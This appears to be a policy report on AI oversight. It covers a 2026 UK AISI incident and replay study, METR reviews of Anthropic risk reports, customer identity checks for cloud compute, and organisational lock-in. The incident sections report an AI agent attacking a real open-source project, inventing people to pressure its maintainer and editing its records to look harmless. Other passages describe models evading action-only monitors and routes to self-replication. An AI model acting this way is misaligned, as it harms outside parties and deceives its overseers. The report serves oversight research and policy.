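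The institute had already examined this risk in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If audits become less reliable, governments will have to depend more on monitoring and investigation. The December report gives some reason to doubt monitoring too. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. This doesn't show that they would try to escape without being told to.

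### The July 2026 incident

In late July the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from inside the network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access allowed, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Both choices were common practice in misuse testing.

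Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of the runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

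The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The misconduct had started three days earlier, so the institute discovered it faster than AI companies discovered most of their incidents in 2026. As at Hugging Face, though, ordinary security monitoring caught the agent, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and then published its report on 4 August.

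The institute recognised what it had found more quickly than OpenAI's on-call staff had in June, and began analysing the incident as both a security and an alignment problem. Having alignment researchers on staff helped, as did OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The institute had published its own findings on cheating that same day, yet it still left internet access open, and its agents began to misbehave four days later. UK AISI concedes that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

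This looks like a mild case of mission lock-in. The designers of a misuse test worry about what a person might later do with the model's abilities, so an open internet connection seems a reasonable risk if it makes the measurement more accurate. The same connection is a hazard when the model itself may attack someone. The institute had people who understood this, but it apparently did not redesign its cyber tests in time. It has since begun adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, and it now requires staff to justify internet access.

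The circumstances excuse some of the agents' conduct. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it not to act against outsiders. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Under that definition, attacking a stranger's project is a failure even if the agent was only trying to finish its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) judged this episode more harshly than the company had judged its own three incidents, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

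Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in general, partly because the conditions were unusual and partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The high rate explains why a fairly small test exposed the problem. If the model had misbehaved in only one run in a thousand, 43 independent runs would have had about a 4% chance of revealing it.

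### The October replay study

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would be stronger evidence about the test than about the model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore replayed the incident to find out whether better information would have prevented it.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to keep the text within the model's length limit. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack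 would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This result may slightly exaggerate the problem, since such an instruction would normally come from the developer or user. Here it appeared in the agent's own notes, where it contradicted the existing plan. Even so, lack of information can't have been the main cause if the model could describe the harm correctly and still attack.

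Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is the likely explanation. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that he or she was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no training data to check this.

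Six of the seven models in this part of the study, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between words and actions depends somewhat on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

For a broader test, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outside party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, the main reason it gave when it did not, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

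| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking | Said results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
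| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

The two zeros in the table have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it met or expected practical obstacles, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome them. OpenAI's two later models did attack, which is consistent with this, although they may differ from GPT-5.5 in other ways. Testers therefore need a capability evaluation to interpret a propensity result, which is one area where the institute's experience with misuse gives it a head start.

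Opus 5.5 mainly gave the right reason for holding back, but it and the other recent Claude models were much more aware than Mythos 5 that the exercise might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Even if recognizing tests had no effect, zero failures in 100 independent scenarios would still leave an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

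The opposite kind of suspicion complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, because a developer could reasonably argue that a model does nothing wrong by attacking a target it correctly says is fake. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said the same thing about a real person, which weakens that defence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but GPT-6 Astra's 32% does not measure how often it would attack real people.

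Companies that rely on monitoring may miss such conduct. According to the study, Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts after the fact would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. However, the study covers only hacking exercises, so it provides no evidence about how often the same models would behave this way in other work.

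### METR and evaluation outside government

Non-governmental groups also act as outside evaluators. METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the part on misalignment in Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models, published in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

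In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but with much less confidence. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

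The institute's existing tests are best suited to checking safety arguments that depend on limited capabilities, but those arguments get weaker with every new model. Evidence about what models tend to do would have to replace them, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) causes the most trouble for that kind of evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Three people reading one document still found serious gaps in a leading company's safety argument, so a government could probably learn a lot from similar reviews at modest cost. But such reviewers can assess only the evidence a developer has chosen to gather.

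METR has done more demanding work elsewhere. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

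Greater access came with less public disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. A government institute might handle such material better, since it could pass confidential evidence to ministers without publishing it.

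Neither METR nor the institute can compel a developer to provide that evidence, as the AI Office in Brussels can. They can, however, check each other's work. The institute is sharing the transcripts of the July incident in its own test with METR, which will review the incident independently.

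## Identity checks on cloud computing customers

Outside evaluators such as METR see only what a developer agrees to show them, but cloud companies have their own records of who rents their servers, who pays and how long each chip runs. They can also cut a customer off. Since 2021, American officials have tried to make these companies check their customers' identities, at first because of foreign hackers and later because of Chinese companies that wanted AI chips. The same checks could also help against a misaligned AI system, but only if its conduct leaves a trace in a provider's records.

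### From banks to cloud providers

The know-your-customer (KYC) rules in the Bank Secrecy Act and its amendments require American banks to identify new customers and verify their identities. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. This monitoring is essential because a customer with genuine identity documents can still launder money.

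The bank reporting rules took a long time to work. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) says that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. Some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold ("structuring"). FinCEN is still adjusting the system, and in November 2026 it proposed, among other changes, revising how often banks must collect information about a business account's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

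The idea of checking customers' identities reached cloud computing through Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could identify the hackers. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would verify their foreign customers. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

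The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs American export controls, combined the two orders in a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A cloud company would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If the customer was foreign, the company would also have had to verify this information, and do the same for anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. These checks would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials, and only the training reports would have depended on how powerful the model was.

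Egan and Heim's proposal, published in the same month as Biden's order, was narrower. It would require detailed checks only of customers whose computing passed a threshold, initially the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could estimate a customer's total without looking at its data. Providers would receive warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and the government could order them to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim also suggested light checks on all other customers.

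### The law in December 2026

Neither proposal has become a general duty. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the instruction to require training reports. Executive Order 13984 is still in place, but the Commerce Department has apparently never finalized the rule it proposed in 2024. American cloud companies can therefore still rent out servers without verifying most customers' identities.

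The existing duties come from export controls and mostly concern China. For years BIS restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not count renting out the same chips over the internet as an export. In January 2025 it tried to address part of this problem with the AI Diffusion Rule, in which it warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign companies train advanced models was a "red flag" because the weights might be sent to a restricted country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

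An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 replaced it. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it regulates the export of chips rather than the cloud service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't require a general identity check, but an operator would struggle to comply without finding out who owns its customers.

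Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), licences for certain advanced chips require buyers in China to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Congress may go further and give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) had announced a Senate version the month before, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about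 suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

All these measures depend on who the customer is or where the customer comes from. Freshfields notes that the Remote Access Security Act defines remote access as access by a "foreign person". The 2024 proposal defined a person as an individual or an entity. An AI system is neither, so under both texts a provider would look for the human or company behind it.

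### Why a training threshold misses a running copy

Training a frontier model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, sustains during training. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

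An eight-chip server running nonstop for a year uses 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 chip-hours, or about 0.1% of that amount. It would take almost 500 years to trigger Egan and Heim's 50% warning.

| Use of computing power | Chip-hours | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | 100% |
| 100 eight-chip servers for a year | 7 million | 10% |
| 700 eight-chip servers for three days | 403,000 | 0.6% |
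| One eight-chip server for a year | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| One eight-chip server for three days | 576 | 0.0008% |

The row with 700 servers gives a generous upper estimate for an attack like the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part over three days. It assumes that each agent had its own server, although one server can usually run many agents at once. Even under that assumption, the attack would have reached less than 1% of the threshold.

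The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but neither of the following changes would make a running copy stand out. A very large model may not fit on eight chips, and if it needed four eight-chip servers, a year's use would be 0.4% of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of SB 53's figure, so if the threshold were set at that level, one server would use 0.5% of it in a year.

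The November 2026 rule is more sensitive because it measures the capacity available to a customer rather than the customer's total use over time. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. At the speed assumed above, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But an eight-chip server reaches only 1% of the threshold, and the rule covers only customers linked to the listed countries.

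Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below their threshold or well above it, which is why a warning level works for training. A running copy of a model would be far below the threshold, as would ordinary businesses that run their own AI services. To notice one eight-chip server within a month, a provider would have to flag every customer who used about 5,800 chip-hours, and nearly all of them would be legitimate.

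A training threshold could still detect a misaligned AI system that tried to train a powerful successor on rented chips. The system would have to place an order worth tens of millions of dollars, and Egan and Heim point out that orders of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. An agent trying only to keep itself running would not need to place such an order.

### A foreign group behind a shell company

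A hacking group, or a company under American export controls, might set up a firm in a third country and rent servers in its name. KYC rules exist largely for this case and would probably handle it fairly well. The provider would have to ask who owned the firm, and could check the answer against public registries, the source of payment and the IP addresses the customer logged in from. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) already traces chip buyers to their ultimate parent company, wherever the buyer is located.

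Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected information from American customers but would have had to verify it only if the account had a foreign owner or part of it was resold to a foreigner. A US-registered shell company that concealed its foreign owners might therefore have escaped the check intended for it. The drafters had a legal reason to limit the check to foreign customers, because Executive Order 13984 was about foreign attackers.

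Resale is the other difficulty, because a supplier that knows its own customer may not know who that customer sells to. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identity checks, and American providers to drop resellers that failed to.

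A determined group will sometimes get past identity checks. Some companies and organisations that commented on an earlier outline of the Commerce Department's rule thought hackers were skilled enough to avoid the checks altogether. But maintaining a false identity takes time and money, and investigators can use the records as a starting point after an attack.

### An AI system using somebody else's account

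An AI system might also rent servers through a person's account, with or without that person's knowledge. Egan and Heim anticipated a similar case in a footnote, in which a model spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure that anyone who obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which uses 86 tasks to test AI models on four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running there. The five models tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many of the separate steps, including starting servers at cloud providers. They struggled with identity checks, which is consistent with the later finding of the *International AI Safety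 Report 2026*. The researchers thought models could soon become able to self-replicate if they improved on the remaining steps or had human help.

These results support identity checks but are more than a year and a half old. RepliBench also provides little evidence about whether a model would try to replicate on its own, because it is a capability evaluation.

Identity checks are most useful against an AI system that applies for an account under an invented name. They are much less useful if the system uses the account of a real person who has already passed, because the provider's records would be accurate but that person would not be the one giving the instructions. The attack on Hugging Face showed that credential theft is a realistic possibility. The agents in that attack also used the victim's own servers without renting anything, and customer checks do not apply to break-ins.

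Providers would have to rely mainly on monitoring here, as banks do. A provider might notice that a quiet account had suddenly started expensive servers, or that someone was logging in from an unfamiliar place. Existing protections against account theft use similar signs, and they don't require establishing whether the thief is human. The owner may also notice the bill. But an owner who is helping the AI system may not complain, and the account's activity may not change suddenly.

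Many customers have agents manage their servers, so providers cannot treat automated use as suspicious in itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, for example, its commands would probably have looked to a cloud provider like any others from the same account.

Customers could register the agents that may act for them and limit what each can spend or start. A provider could then ask a human to confirm anything beyond those limits. This would make it harder for an agent to expand unnoticed, though it would not stop a person who wanted to help the agent.

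### A model on its developer's own cluster

In most of the 2026 incidents, the agents did not need to rent computers because they were already running on ones provided by their developers or the developers' contractors. Where those computers belonged to a cloud company, a KYC check would have identified a real, well-known AI developer. Even verifying every director and shareholder would not have shown the provider what the agents were doing.

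A training threshold wouldn't help either. Frontier developers routinely exceed it, so the government would learn from the resulting report only that a known frontier developer was training a frontier model.

If the developer owns its data centres, there is no outside customer to check. Egan and Heim thought it could also be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use of computing power, but they expected the government to need additional legal authority for this. Their proposal also largely excludes the computing power that models use after training, although that is when an agent takes most of its actions.

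Account records could still help after an attack. Hugging Face waited a week to learn whose agents had broken in. If the attack had come from servers rented in the developer's name, the cloud provider could have matched the servers' internet addresses to the account within hours. This would not have worked if the agents had relayed their traffic through other people's machines.

### What could be reused and what would have to be added

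| Tool | Possible use against misalignment | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Tracing an attacking server to a developer or account holder | Verified domestic customers and a quick way for victims to ask |
| Contacts at cloud providers | Warning other providers about a stolen account or an escaped model | Staff on call and legal protection for sharing information |
| Shut-off powers | Stopping a copy of a model on rented servers | Authority to act because of a model's conduct, within hours |
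| Workload monitoring | Noticing sudden growth or unusual outgoing traffic | Signals other than total computing power, and limits on their use |

The contacts would be the easiest to adapt. BIS estimated in 2024 that about 25 core providers operated in the United States, few enough for a government to know whom to call at each. Providers might worry that sharing customer information with competitors would break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that American regulators have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, so providers could perhaps use the same arrangements to share information about an escaped model.

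Shut-off powers would need more work. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department restrict foreign customers or whole countries linked to cyberattacks, but only after an investigation. The restriction would have taken effect 30 days after publication, whereas the Hugging Face attack was over in three days. Egan and Heim's proposed power to make a provider pause a customer could be quicker, but it would apply to customers who had broken the scheme's rules, and a developer with a misaligned model might have followed all of them.

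Pausing a developer's account can also stop much more than the misbehaving agents. If a government cut off OpenAI's account because some agents in a test were misbehaving, it might take down services that hundreds of millions of people use. The provider would need to stop a particular job or block its access to the internet. Often only the developer would know which job to stop, so the power to order a pause would have to come with a duty on developers to identify the job and stop it themselves.

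Monitoring needs the most change. Egan and Heim intended their measures to show whether a customer is training a large model, and planned to study whether network traffic patterns could distinguish training from ordinary use. That distinction doesn't show whether a model in ordinary use is following its instructions. Outgoing traffic to unfamiliar systems is a more promising signal, and it exposed the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident. But an agent doing legitimate research also contacts many unfamiliar websites, and a cloud provider would know much less than the institute did about what the machine was supposed to be doing.

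### Privacy, cost and evasion

Egan and Heim could promise customers considerable privacy because their scheme needs little more than identities and billing data. Detecting misalignment would require more intrusive monitoring, because a customer's total computing use is weak evidence of it. A government would be asking providers to inspect the traffic of many innocent customers to find very few runaway agents. Cloud companies sell confidentiality, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

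The cost depends mainly on how many customers the checks cover. BIS estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, for an industry total of between $78,000 and $72 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many resellers the rule would affect, and put the number of companies at between 25 and 1,837. It also assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which seems low for the largest providers. Verifying American customers too would raise the cost. Banking shows how far costs can grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Their scheme would be much cheaper because it would affect only a handful of customers, but for the same reason it would miss a single running copy of a model.

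Evading these checks may be easier for an AI system than for a company that wants to train a frontier model. The company can split its work into smaller projects to stay below the thresholds, as bank customers split their deposits, but it will usually want thousands of chips connected in one place. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so a system spread across ten providers would stay far below every threshold even if it wasn't trying to. Providers could compare records to find a customer who uses several names, and privacy-preserving techniques would let them do so without revealing their full customer lists. But they would find nothing if each copy used a different person's account.

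Checks in one country can also push customers elsewhere. Some commenters warned the Commerce Department that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, and Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar rules for this reason. An escaped model could likewise use whichever provider had the weakest checks.

Privacy is much less of a problem on a developer's own cluster, where the developer would be monitoring its own models. A law could require the developer to record which model ran on which machines, with what permissions and outside connections, and to store those logs where the agents could not change them. This would cost the developer something, but nobody would have to inspect unrelated customers' work. Given where the 2026 incidents happened, this requirement would probably do more against misalignment than a stricter identity check.

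## How organisations fit new problems into existing missions

Several organisations mistook misalignment for a more familiar problem in 2026. OpenAI's on-call staff repaired a software flaw, Services Australia handled an email about a rogue agent as a bug report, and California's emergency office treated the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Political scientists and economists have studied such mistakes for decades, mostly in agencies unrelated to AI. Much of their work gives reasons to expect mission lock-in, but some explains how old institutions successfully take on new work.

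### Missions, routines and ready-made solutions

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argues that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work its staff must do well for the agency to succeed. Front-line staff, or operators, shape that culture most. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) explains that they define it through what they do, how they do it and what they teach newcomers. Managers protect them from political turbulence, while executives defend the agency's turf and seek money and support. A legislature can therefore give an agency a new duty without changing its operators' daily work.

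Some agencies dislike new work so much that they turn down money and power to avoid it. In a review of Wilson's book, the policy consultant davekasten retells the case of the US Social Security Administration. Its staff took pride in paying pensions on time and cheered when the agency extended its opening hours to evenings and weekends. Then the agency had to run disability benefits, which meant deciding who was really disabled and refusing everyone else. It missed deadlines, morale collapsed and conflict with Congress dragged on. The FBI did not want money for drug investigations, because it could not solve drug trafficking the way it could solve a kidnapping. The Department of Agriculture tried to give up the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

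These cases seem to conflict with the common belief that bureaucrats always want bigger budgets. Wilson rejected such simple rules, writing that agencies "are not billiard balls driven hither and yon" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, 2012). The Social Security case also suggests that a new problem fits an agency when the daily work is similar, even if the subject is not. Pensions and disability benefits were both payments to the public, but staff had to pay pensions promptly, while disability benefits required them to judge applicants. If so, misalignment should suit a specialist who already tests models for hacking skills better than an investigator used to looking for a human suspect.

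Wilson's explanation depends on what staff want to do, but Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988) explains how an organisation can get stuck even when everyone is willing to change. Organisations act mostly through routines. They keep routines whose results meet their targets, and they get better at whatever routines they use. An organisation falls into a "competency trap" when good results with an inferior procedure lead it to keep practising that procedure, so it never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

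The learning curve that Levitt and March take from studies of aircraft production shows how this can happen. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the *n*th costs:

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.32, so that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about a fifth. A procedure that cost 100 the first time costs about 11 the thousandth time. A better procedure costs 50 the first time and improves at the same rate, so it costs half as much for any given amount of experience. But an organisation that has used only the first procedure compares a cost of 11 with a cost of 50. It would have to use the better procedure about 115 times before the cost fell to 11, and a manager with an annual budget may well give up before then.

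Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples of the trap. They say organisations are less likely to stay in it if the new procedure is much better than the old one or if people learn it quickly. Shared tools help people learn new procedures quickly. For instance, testers at the UK AI Security Institute can use the same software for capability and propensity evaluations.

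An organisation can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which people credit their routines with results those routines did little to cause. An agency that guards against a rare disaster is especially prone to this, because nearly every year ends without one whatever the agency does, and each quiet year seems to confirm that its methods work. People also tend to attribute too much to individuals' deliberate acts. An investigator with that habit will look for the person behind an AI agent's attack even when nobody ordered it.

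Organisations sometimes have a solution before they have a problem for it to solve. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) studies universities as examples of "organized anarchies", organisations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and a changing cast of participants. Their decisions depend partly on which problems, people and proposals happen to be present at the same time. Some of the proposals are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Levine's *In defense of institutions as "garbage cans"* gives the example of a professor who keeps calling for a new post. The professor can present the post as a remedy for falling enrolment one year and for weak research the next.

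Identity checks on cloud customers have a similar history. American officials aimed them at foreign hackers, then at Chinese companies, and could next offer them as a defence against escaped models. This history is a reason to test whether the checks suit the new problem before relying on them, because their supporters would probably recommend them either way. They could still be a good idea, since a ready-made solution sometimes fits and is quick to apply.

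### American intelligence before September 2001

In *Spying Blind*, the best-known study of a government failing to adapt to a new threat, Zegart uses interviews with more than 70 senior officials to explain why the CIA and FBI did not adapt enough to terrorism after the Cold War. Political leaders knew that the danger was growing and the agencies urgently needed reform, but they could not get the changes they wanted. Zegart blames resistance inside the agencies, the self-interest of politicians and career officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. By Zegart's count, the two agencies missed 23 opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot as a result.

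One of those failures concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda operatives meet in Kuala Lumpur and learned that al-Mihdhar had a visa allowing repeated visits to the United States. He then entered the country, got a driving licence and took flying lessons. The CIA did not share what it knew with other agencies until 19 days before the attacks, according to the Wilson Center's account of a talk by Zegart. The FBI's weakness was that it was best at collecting evidence after a crime, which is little use against people who plan to die committing one. Zegart called the chapter on the bureau's role "Evidence Teams at the Ready".

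Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that the CIA succeeded strategically before the September 11 attacks and failed only tactically, by not uncovering the plot. Without outside pressure, the agency had already brought officers from different disciplines together in a counterterrorism centre and set up a special unit on Osama bin Laden. By early 2001 the intelligence community's annual assessment ranked international terrorism, and bin Laden's group in particular, as the top threat to American security. Zegart debated the subject with two critics, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006).

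Both accounts can be largely right, because they measure different things. The CIA changed what it studied but still kept information to itself. A new unit is therefore weak evidence that an agency has adapted, unless other units also change their routines.

Zegart's count of missed opportunities also benefits from hindsight. Officials at the time had to find the relevant clues among many leads that went nowhere, without knowing how the plot would end. This objection applies less to the al-Mihdhar case than to most, since the CIA had already identified him and only needed to share what it knew.

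### Path dependence and the Pólya urn

Competency traps are one source of path dependence. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how path dependence can arise in markets where buyers choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Random events can give one technology an early lead, which then attracts further buyers. The economy may end up locked into a worse technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to get it out. Similarly, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a gauge the more connecting lines use it, so each new line has a reason to copy its neighbours.

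Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, extended the idea to government. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes four features that, according to Pierson, make politics especially prone to path dependence:

- People have to act together to change anything, so few want to move first.
- Institutions are dense, and many rules bind everyone at once.
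- Those in power can use their authority to gain more of it.
- Politics is complex and opaque, which makes mistakes hard to see and correct.

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how much a head start can matter. The urn starts with four balls marked "misuse" and one marked "misalignment". Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. Each ball stands for a unit of an agency's capacity, such as a trained investigator, and each draw stands for a piece of work that uses that capacity and adds to it.

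Misuse starts with 80% of the balls. After one draw its share is 5/6 with probability 4/5, or 4/6 with probability 1/5, so the expected share is:

(4/5 × 5/6) + (1/5 × 4/6) = 4/5

The same holds at every later step. If *m* of the *N* balls are for misuse, the expected share after the next draw is:

(*m*/*N*) × (*m* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + ((*N* − *m*)/*N*) × *m*/(*N* + 1) = *m*/*N*

The expected misuse share therefore stays at 80% however long the process continues. The share in any one urn moves around at first and then settles, because each new ball makes less difference as the urn fills up. With this starting mix, the probability that at most *k* of the first *n* draws are for misuse is:

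(*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)(*k* + 4) ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4)]

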